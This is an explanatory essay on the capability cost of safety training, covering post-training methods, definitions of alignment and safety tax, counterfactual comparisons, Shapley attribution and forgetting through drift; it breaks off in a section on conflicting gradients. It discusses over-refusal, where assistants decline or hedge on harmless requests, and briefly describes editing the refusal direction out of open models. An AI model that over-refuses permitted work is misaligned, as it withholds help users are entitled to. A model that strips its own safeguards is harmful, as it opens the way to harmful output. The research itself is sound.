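# How Much Capability Does Safety Training Cost? Separating Its Effect from the Rest of Post-Training

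## Post-training and the meanings of "alignment tax"

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Models often score worse on certain tests after post-training. Researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", alignment being the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People often see this loss as a result of making models safer.

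Developers combine safety training, the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful outputs, with training for conversation, mathematics, coding and much else. A drop in capability between the base model and the finished assistant could come from any of these, so a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that safety training caused it.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gives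 Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

Developers post-train a base model with three methods. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the base model to reproduce the responses. This is still next-word prediction, but the model is trained to predict only the words of the response. SFT mostly teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

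Preference optimisation uses a different signal, a judgement about which of two responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score $r$. They fit the scores to people's choices on the assumption that a person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

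so that only the difference between two scores matters. Then they train the assistant to write high-scoring responses without drifting too far from where it started. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity they maximise is, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant now gives to the response, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability it gave after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later shortcut to the same objective: developers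 adjust the assistant on the pairs of responses directly and skip the separate reward model.

The newest of the three methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and the model earns a reward only if the answer passes. The program might check whether a sum is right or whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives its entire recipe, so readers can see where safety examples enter. The counts below are rounded, and the preference column counts a pool from which the team drew somewhat different mixtures for different model sizes.

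| Kind of prompt | SFT | Preference optimisation (DPO) | In RLVR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,000 | 35,000 | Yes |
| Coding | 142,000 | 14,000 | No |
| General chat | 117,000 | 158,000 | No |
| Safety and non-compliance | 111,000 | 64,000 | No |
| Knowledge recall | 105,000 | 36,000 | No |
| Several languages | 100,000 | 32,000 | No |
| Precise instruction following | 30,000 | 85,000 | Yes |

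Safety prompts made up about 12% of the SFT data and 15% of the preference pool, and RLVR had none, so no stage in this recipe was devoted only to safety. Comparing the model's scores before and after SFT would measure the combined effect of a hundred thousand safety prompts and eight hundred thousand others.

Post-training recipes have since become harder to separate into their components. Lambert describes several recent models whose developers started from a shared SFT model, trained specialists from it, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merged the specialists' skills into a single student model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each.

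Individual training items are much simpler than the recipes. An ordinary SFT item might pair "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues, with five ideas. A safety item might pair a request for help planning a bank robbery with a short, polite refusal. For preference optimisation, the robbery request would come with two responses, one that helps and one that refuses, and a label marking the refusal as better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered pairs of roughly this kind at Anthropic by asking contractors to provoke a model into harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two at each turn.

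### Safety is an aim, RLHF is a method

Training handles the career item and the robbery item in the same way. In the RLHF formula, $r$ rewards whatever the raters preferred, whether that was accuracy, a warm tone or a refusal, and no term refers to harm. Developers can use SFT, DPO and RLHF to pursue safety, but these methods serve other aims just as well.

InstructGPT was trained with the method used for safety training, but with little of the same aim. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and they left the refusal of harmful requests to later work. The finished model usually followed users' instructions even when doing so might cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3, its base model. Yet the most frequently cited alignment tax comes from InstructGPT, which lost performance on reading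 comprehension and translation tests. Training to refuse did not cause those losses. InstructGPT does not fully separate the method from safety aims, since the raters' instructions also covered truthfulness and toxic or biased language. But Bai and colleagues, who had good reason to compare InstructGPT closely with their own project, described it as having no harmlessness training.

Developers can also make models safer without RLHF. Tülu 3 learned its refusals through SFT and DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) teaches safety with verifiable rewards, a technique most developers associate with mathematics. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made models less toxic without further training by placing 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request.

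Bai and colleagues came nearest to separating the two in a single project. They collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used RLHF to train some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both. The method was the same, but the models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. However, their main test of ability compared models trained on both sets of data with the raw base models, so it shows the combined effect on test scores but not how much the harmlessness data contributed.

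The claim that RLHF lowered a score is therefore separate from the claim that safety training lowered it, and either can be true without the other. For example, RLHF can make a helpfulness-only model worse at translation, even though that model has had no safety training. Safety training can also lower a score without any RLHF, as when a model learns to refuse through SFT and gets worse at algebra as a result.

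### How the term narrowed

"Alignment tax" originally meant the extra cost of making an AI aligned, rather than a loss in test scores. The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose 2017 essay on the subject is titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Christiano had in mind a possible gap between an AI that is competent and one that is reliably trying to do what he wants, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A reader's summary beneath his post *AI alignment landscape* defines it as the extra technical cost of safety.

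This was a broad idea about future systems, and the tax could take any form. The LessWrong wiki's entry *alignment tax* includes developers' time and computing power as well as lost performance. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

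Askell and colleagues tested whether aligned models, meaning helpful, honest and harmless ones, are weaker than "raw or unaligned models". They ran the same tests with and without their 14 conversations in the prompt. On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did clearly worse with the conversations, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the conversations, although trivial changes in formatting moved the scores by much more. None of the 14 conversations contained a refusal, so the first measured alignment tax, like InstructGPT's a few months later, did not come from learning to refuse. The team warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

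Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later divided the idea again in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. To the performance tax he added a development tax, which covers researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback, and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before a product can be released. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing the aligned model needs per answer to match the unaligned model's score, which can be converted into money. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match that score, its tax is 100%. Few studies of safety training use this measure, and most report differences in test scores.

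The phrase "safety tax" had circulated as a loose synonym. It took on a narrower meaning in 2025, when Huang and colleagues, in *Safety Tax* (2025), applied it to the reasoning ability that a model loses when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, has mostly kept that meaning. *SAVeR$^2$* defines it formally. In simpler notation, let $R_{\text{before}}$ be the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and $R_{\text{after}}$ its score afterwards. Then

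$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\; R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})$$

so a model that reasons as well as before, or better, has paid nothing. There is a trap in the vocabulary here, because *SAVeR$^2$* calls the starting point the "base" model. It is a finished reasoning model that has already been through a good deal of post-training, and a loss measured from there is a different quantity from one measured from a model that has only ever predicted text.

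Researchers do not yet use the term "alignment tax" consistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a synonym for "safety tax".

### Three different costs

The terms are clearer if "alignment tax" means any loss of ability that post-training as a whole causes, and "safety tax" means the part of that loss that safety training causes. Alignment tax is measured against the base model, and the InstructGPT losses are an example. Safety tax has to be measured against a model that went through all the same post-training except safety training. Such a model is much harder to obtain, because developers seldom release one.

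A third kind of alignment tax is over-refusal, in which the assistant declines or hedges on a harmless request. Bai and colleagues warned early on that too much concern with avoiding harm leads to "safe" responses that do not meet the user's need. A model can over-refuse without becoming less capable, so a mathematics test would show no change even though a nurse asking about drug doses would notice at once. Leike counted such refusals as a performance tax and pointed out that human ratings of InstructGPT did not capture it.

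Even over-caution does not always come from safety training. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. The team suspected that this hedging, which a user today might well blame on safety training, came from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows.

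### Why the size of the tax matters

Developers decide how much safety training to do partly based on how large they think the alignment tax is. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", since a tax gives people a reason to use models that are less aligned and more capable. Leike thought that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he added that the products differed in other ways. He thought the tax matters far less when a company uses AI internally for alignment research, where it has no customers to lose and a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be tolerable.

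Under this kind of pressure, blaming the wrong part of post-training can be harmful. Suppose a company sees its assistant fall behind the base model on some test, blames the safety data and removes half of it. If SFT on general chat caused the fall, the model becomes less safe and does no better on the test. A company can also make the opposite mistake if it looks only at overall scores. When they rise, it may conclude that safety training didn't reduce capability, even though gains from the rest of post-training have hidden a real loss.

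### How much of the tax is avoidable

Researchers disagree about whether making a model safer must reduce its capabilities. Wang and colleagues argue that safety tuning inevitably sacrifices some general performance. "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI", a 2021 LessWrong essay, argues something similar about future systems. Bai and colleagues found evidence of tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other. But a reward model trained on both kinds of data could learn both, and larger ones did so more easily.

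The same team is near the other end of the dispute, answering "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities. Small models got worse, which the team called a severe tax, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples in the prompt and held steady when tested with them. A 2024 essay listed under *alignment tax* on LessWrong goes further and argues for a negative tax, where alignment makes a system more capable. The findings of Bai and colleagues are good evidence that post-training as a whole need not lower scores. They are weaker evidence about safety training, because the comparison with the base model also includes the gains from helpfulness training. The models and tests also date from 2022, before anyone trained models for long chains of reasoning, and most recent reports of a safety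 tax come from models trained that way.

A middle position is that the tax is real but largely an artefact of poor data or crude training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work and lists several predecessors. One group filtered safety examples from an existing reasoning model for quality. Another found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. A third kept the data unchanged and froze the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. If the loss changes this much with the choice of examples, the aim of safety alone cannot determine its size.

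Defenders of the stricter view can reply that a smaller tax still reflects a trade-off. The two sides disagree about what happens when developers hold a model's safety constant and keep improving the data. The loss should shrink towards zero if poor data is the cause, but some of it should remain however good the examples become if the trade-off is built in.

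## What it means to attribute a loss to safety training

To find out how much capability an assistant lost to safety training, researchers would compare its score with that of a model that had the same post-training except the safety part, but usually nobody has trained that second model.

Medical trials rest on the same idea, since a drug's effect is the difference between how patients fare with it and how they would have fared without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply this to the stages of a model's training. They define the effect of a stage as

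$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

where $Y(1)$ is the finished model's performance and $Y(0)$ is the performance it would have had if the updates from that stage had never happened. A negative $\tau$ means that the stage did harm. A developer who has trained one model knows only $Y(1)$. To get $Y(0)$, Zhang and colleagues returned to the checkpoint before the stage, skipped the stage and ran all the later ones from there. The rerun matters because later training can repair earlier damage or make it worse, and a comparison of the checkpoints on either side of the stage would miss both.

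Safety training is often not a separate stage (it was not for Tülu 3), and stages with other purposes also change how safe a model is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 models through post-training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The ordinary assistant's rate was 3.0% after SFT, but preference optimisation raised it, and it was 3.9% at the end of post-training.

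It is therefore better to define safety training by its data than by its stage. Let $G$ be all the general post-training, $S$ the safety training, and $v$ the average test score of models trained with the ingredients in brackets. Then

$$\text{cost of safety training} = v(G) - v(G + S)$$

A positive result is a loss of capability, and a negative one is a gain. The score has to be an average over several training runs because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models.

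The formula doesn't specify when in training $S$ would have come, or whether researchers who remove it should train on fewer examples or put something else in its place. Studies settle these points differently, mostly through their choice of baseline.

### The baselines in use

The base model is the easiest baseline to obtain, but researchers who measure from it attribute all the effects of post-training to safety training, including any gains. They can also miss some safety training, because developers sometimes start it before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data about aligned and misaligned AI to the training of the base model. Even adding it only in the final 1% of that training changed how often the base model gave misaligned answers.

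Studies of reasoning models usually compare the model before and after a separate safety stage, as *Safety Tax* does. Both versions have had the same earlier training in conversation, mathematics and coding, so that training cannot explain the difference between them. But the difference still includes the effect of further training in general, because training on any new text can overwrite older skills, even if the text contains no refusals.

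*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines why ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe, and its method could also help explain capability losses from safety training. It compares two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same harmless questions, one with answers written by people and the other with answers the model itself had written. The second copy gave far fewer harmful responses, so the damage came mainly from unfamiliar content rather than from the process of fine-tuning. A study of safety training could similarly compare training on refusals with training on harmless but unfamiliar text. If both lower a model's mathematical ability by the same amount, the loss is not specific to refusals.

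Researchers who have the full training recipe can rerun it without the safety data. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) does this for both SFT and preference optimisation, and finds that capability changes only modestly. This comes close to the formula, because the general training is present in both runs and the safety examples keep their normal place in the mixture. However, the run without safety data has fewer examples overall, which alone could change the score.

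To remove the difference in training length, researchers replace the safety examples with harmless control examples of similar number, length and style. Both models then train for equally long and differ only in what those examples contain. Other experiments can be mistaken for this one. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on 10,000 safety examples mixed with 10,000 general examples. This shows whether general data protects a model during safety training, but it is not a control, which would have used the general examples alone.

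Some companies also have a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers every request. It is usually an imperfect substitute for the missing model, because it differs from the ordinary version in more than the absence of safety data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of its post-training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. If this model beat the ordinary GPT-4o on a test, the reason could be the removal of safety data or the extra training in compliance.

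Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can edit the refusals out of a finished model. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) do this to several open models in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. Refusal in these models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity, and the edit changes the weights so that the model no longer produces activity along that direction. They prefer this to training a substitute model, because companies keep their safety data private and a substitute would differ from the original in unknown ways. But the edited copy keeps any other effect of the safety training. If that training made the original worse at algebra, the copy is worse too, and comparing the two would not reveal the loss.

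### Two published definitions

Two papers from 2026 give formulas that measure the tax against a model from earlier in training, rather than against one trained without safety training.

Sun and colleagues write the alignment tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on tests of general ability, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is a pre-trained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after safety training. They describe $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ as a model trained on next-word prediction, in other words a base model. Taken literally, the formula attributes all of post-training to safety. Their experiments do something else. They start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, two finished assistants, and measure losses from there, so the numbers they report are not the quantity they define.

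Sun and colleagues' summary score can also hide a loss of general capability, because it averages the percentage change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. After SFT and DPO on safety data, the Qwen model shows an average gain of 34%, even though all six of its general scores fell. About 31 of the 34 points come from one safety test, on which the model's score rose from 16.0 to 65.8. Sun and colleagues warn readers to look at the individual tests as well.

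The other formula is the safety tax in *SAVeR$^2$* by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team led by a different Sun. It is the drop in reasoning score from before safety training to after, with any gain counted as zero. According to the paper, this "directly attributes the reasoning degradation to the safety-alignment process". That would be correct if the model trained only on safety data between the two scores, but the paper's safety stage also includes mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Suppose a model starts at 60, would have reached 66 with the reasoning data alone, and ends at 62 with both. The formula gives a tax of zero, even though the model would have scored 4 points higher without the safety data.

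Counting gains as zero also creates a bias. If safety training had no effect, but chance moved each measured difference with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax over many experiments would be about 0.8 points instead of zero, because chance losses would count and chance gains would not. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends keeping the sign of each difference because alignment sometimes improves a model's abilities.

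*SAVeR$^2$* also contains a better comparison, between training with and without safety data. To develop a method that adjusts safety updates when they conflict with reasoning, the paper defines a tax for each training step as the model's reasoning performance after an update on reasoning data alone, minus its performance after an update on reasoning and safety data together. This comparison covers only one step at a time, though, and when the paper proves a limit on the total tax, it again measures from the starting model.

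Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as an inevitable loss, so nobody who used their definition could report a tax of zero.

### Four models and several answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A developer trains four models from the same base and gives them all the same mathematics test.

| Post-training | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| General tuning only | 70 |
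| Safety training only | 48 |
| Both | 62 |

Safety training lowers the score by 2 points when the developer adds it to the base model (50 to 48) and by 8 points when added to general tuning (70 to 62). Someone who compares only the base model with the finished assistant sees a 12-point gain (50 to 62) and no loss.

If the two kinds of training worked independently, the last model would score 68, the base score plus 20 for general tuning minus 2 for safety. The 6-point shortfall from that score is an interaction, a loss that appears only when both are present. Perhaps general tuning taught the model to write out long solutions and safety training made it cut them short. The base model could lose little this way because it seldom wrote long solutions.

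It isn't obvious which ingredient should take the blame for an interaction. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides it by averaging over every order in which the ingredients could be added. For $n$ ingredients, the share of ingredient $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $C$ runs over every combination of the other ingredients, including none, and $|C|$ is the number of ingredients in it. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly those ingredients come before $i$. With two ingredients, each order counts for half. Safety training gets the average of −2 and −8, a cost of 5 points. General tuning gets the average of +20 and +14, a gain of 17, and the two shares add up to the overall gain of 12.

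This method is attractive because the shares always add up to the total. *Who's responsible?* (2019), which uses it to divide a model's performance between the training data and the learning algorithm, notes that it is the only division satisfying four principles of fairness. But an ingredient's fair share can differ from the effect of adding or removing it. Safety training's share here is 5 points, yet no decision open to this developer would change the score by that amount. Adding safety training to the base model lowers the score by 2 points, and dropping it from the full recipe raises the score by 8.

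The developer then trains a fifth model on the general data plus control data, and it scores 65. So 5 of the 8 lost points come from further tuning of that length and style, whatever its content, and the other 3 come from the safety content. Each of these numbers is useful for a different decision.

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished assistant | Gain of 12 | Did post-training as a whole help on this test? |
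| Base model and safety training only | Loss of 2 | What does safety training do to a model with no other post-training? |
| General tuning only and both | Loss of 8 | How much would the product gain if we dropped safety training and put nothing in its place? |
| Shapley value | Loss of 5 | How should we divide the overall change between the two kinds of training? |
| General tuning only and control data | Loss of 5 | How much might we save with a gentler way of training, whatever the examples say? |
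| Control data and both | Loss of 3 | How much might we save by changing what the safety examples say? |

A developer who wants to know whether safety training is making the product worse at mathematics should usually look first at the full 8-point loss. The developer can then use the split into 5 and 3 to decide where to look for a remedy. If 5 of the points come from further tuning of any kind, replacing the refusals with other text of the same sort would recover only the other 3.

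Real recipes have more than two ingredients, and the number of models needed grows quickly. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, point out that $n$ sources of data require $2^n - 1$ training runs, so the seven kinds of prompt in Tülu 3 would need 127.

Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by recording the updates made during training and calculating approximately how the finished model would differ without some of them. The correlation between their estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that detects toxic comments, and 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classifies photographs of faces. The possible error grows quickly with the amount of training that follows the stage being studied. The method also had more trouble picking out corrupted images when the team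 scattered them evenly through the training data, as safety examples are in a mixture like Tülu 3's. Nobody yet knows whether the method works for large models.

### When the order of training matters

The example assumed that "both" gives a single score. In practice, a developer might train on safety first, last or throughout, and could get three different models with different scores. The orders in the Shapley formula don't capture this difference, because they are only part of the calculation and all use the same four scores.

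Tamine and colleagues show that, with DPO and similar methods, the order of training stages should not matter if every stage reaches its exact optimum. Each data source then shifts the model's preference between two responses by a fixed amount, regardless of earlier training. This lets them calculate the combined effect of any set of sources from models trained on one source each, so nine sources need nine runs instead of 511. They tested this on nine sources of general preference data and found that changing the order altered the models' preferences at most twice as much as retraining with a new random seed. Their calculation can only score existing responses, so it could not produce a score for a mathematics test in which the model writes its own solutions.

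Safety and helpfulness may not combine neatly. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models with DPO on tasks that use simulated tools. One task asks the model to raise a patient's drug dose but doesn't specify the new dose. The safe response is to ask for the dose rather than guess. Plaut trained the models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both at once, and on one after the other in both orders.

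84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, but only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training, depending on the settings. The models that learned helpfulness last were therefore more helpful and less safe than those that learned safety last, although both had trained on the same two objectives. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak, and helpfulness on these tasks is not the same as general ability. Even so, the results contradict the ideal theory, which predicts the same model in either order.

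Other work also suggests that timing matters. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) finds that examples contribute less when a model trains on them later, which Shapley values from retraining cannot show. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts safety training before post-training and follows it with SFT on general data only. The models kept most of their safety, and the safety stage improved their general ability over the base model. But that stage also taught general reasoning, so the safety content itself may still have reduced capability. Before using an estimate of capability loss, a developer should at least check that it comes from a pipeline with the same order of training stages.

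### Displacement

Developers often have a fixed budget for training, so every safety example takes the place of another example. A model can then get worse at mathematics because it has seen fewer mathematics problems. This loss, called displacement, can occur even if the safety examples themselves do no harm.

To check the results from their edited models, Yoon and colleagues trained two models from the same base on 80,000 examples each. The two shared 60,000 instructions, divided equally between six languages. For the remaining 20,000 examples, one model got more instructions of the same kind, and the other got safety examples in English. The safety examples therefore replaced instructions, although Yoon and colleagues describe the contrast as "exactly the addition of the safety-alignment objective". The safety-trained model got 10,000 instructions in Thai, compared with about 13,300 for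 the other model. If the safety-trained model writes worse answers in Thai, the missing instructions may be part of the reason.

Whether to count displacement as a loss depends on the decision being made. If a company can train on only 80,000 examples, it gives up 20,000 useful ones to make room for safety data and should include that loss. If it can extend training, it can avoid the loss and should leave it out. The control data has to match this choice. If the control examples teach the skill being tested, the comparison includes the value of what the safety data displaced. If they are harmless but teach nothing relevant, the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of the safety content alone.

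### Comparing costs at equal safety

Models can have more or less safety training, but all these comparisons treat it as something a model either has or lacks. In *Safety Tax*, one set of safety examples reduced a model's average reasoning accuracy by about 7% and another reduced it by about 31%. The second set also made the model safer than the first did. A developer cannot tell which set offers the better trade-off without knowing how much accuracy the model would lose if the first set were used to reach that higher level of safety.

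A method can also seem to preserve capability because it teaches less safety. When Sun and colleagues mixed general examples into the safety SFT of their Qwen model, its accuracy on short factual questions was 3.5%, slightly higher than before any safety training. Without the general examples, it was 0.8%. But the model scored only 70 on a test of resisting harmful requests with the general examples, compared with 90 without. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that in some languages, Qwen3 users seemed to lose very little from safety training because the model's safeguards often failed there.

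Canale therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. The target limits how often the model may give harmful answers, and it also limits how often it may refuse harmless requests. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything. In the earlier notation,

$$\text{cost at target } t = v(G) - v(G + S_t)$$

where $S_t$ is just enough safety training to meet the target $t$. Researchers can find it by training models on increasing amounts of safety data until one passes. If none does, the method has no cost at that target, because it cannot reach it.

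Even at equal safety, a measured loss in capability reflects one particular training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* starts from a model with 57.8% average accuracy on reasoning tests. SFT on a set of short refusals lowered accuracy by about 39 points, to 18.5%. SFT on the same set, reworked to be closer to the model's own way of writing, lowered it by only about 9 points, to 48.7%, and the resulting model was about as safe as the first or safer.

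## Explanations of how safety training could lower other skills

Rewording the same refusals can greatly reduce the loss of other skills, so the decision to train for safety cannot be the whole cause. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Training may move the model so far from its earlier outputs that its older skills get worse (drift). Becoming safer may require changes to the weights that directly undo a skill (conflict). The model may keep the skill but stop showing it (suppression). Or it may learn to respond to a coincidence in the training data, such as a word that appears mostly in harmful requests (accidental association).

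Conflict and suppression are the only explanations in which other skills drop because of what the safety examples teach. Drift and accidental association could result from training on any data, including poetry or tax law, and a developer could reduce them without making the model less safe.

### Drift

Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to the drift explanation, the loss depends on how far training changes the model's outputs. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. Then

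$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero if every response has the same probability under both models. It is large when the trained model gives a very low probability to a response that the original often produced. Suppose the original model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If training changes both to 50%, the divergence is 0.37, and if training swaps the two percentages, it is 1.76.

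In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this number, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, repeated each training run with many settings, and gave the resulting models six unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning taught the new task with almost no loss on the other tests. When SFT reached similar scores on the new task, the model got worse at older skills.

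To look for the cause, the researchers trained a much smaller, three-layer network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%. For the language models, the KL-based curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

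The team also used the small network to test whether reinforcement learning itself protects old skills. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so the task has many perfect solutions. The team calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of training data seems to matter more than the algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of responses it already tends to give.

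*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across 18 trained models, covering two small starting models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation between divergence and the average drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. A Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 35 points on other tasks after learning from its own answers and 29 after learning from a larger model's answers, even though the larger model's answers caused more divergence.

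The gap between 71% and 27% probably overstates the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely than a line. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose divergences differed widely in scale, never exceeding 48 on general knowledge but reaching 1,255 on arithmetic. Within every task, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. But a third check, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, each calculated from only six data points. Drift probably contributes to forgetting, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of a loss. Shenfeld and colleagues add that nobody yet knows why a large shift on one task damages others.

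If drift is the cause, on-policy data should help, because training on text the model has just written cannot move it far from its current behavior. The text has to be recent. Chen and colleagues found that the model still forgot a great deal after SFT on answers it had written before training began, but forgot little or nothing when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

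In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with safety training on five reasoning models. They took their prompts from a single dataset and varied how the models learned to respond. The figures below are reasoning scores averaged over the five models.

| Training | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 68.3 |
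| SFT on a larger model's responses | 63.8 |
| SFT on responses the model wrote in advance | 64.8 |
| On-policy training | 67.9 |

In the on-policy version, the model writes a response and a frozen copy of the model, given an added safety instruction, corrects it word by word. This removed nearly all of the average loss, though the smallest model still lost almost 4 points. The resulting models were also safer overall than those from either kind of SFT. The result fits the drift explanation well, but besides changing who writes the text, the method pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on harmless prompts, which would protect its skills under almost any explanation.

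Other safety studies show the same general pattern. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares the two kinds of training using the same safety-trained teacher and finds that on-policy training largely preserves the model's usefulness. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, adding more safety examples in their original wording increased the shift and the accuracy loss, while rewriting more of them reduced both.

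### Conflicting gradients

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Safety examples and mathematics problems produce different gradients. If these point in opposing directions, a step that makes the model safer also makes it worse at mathematics.

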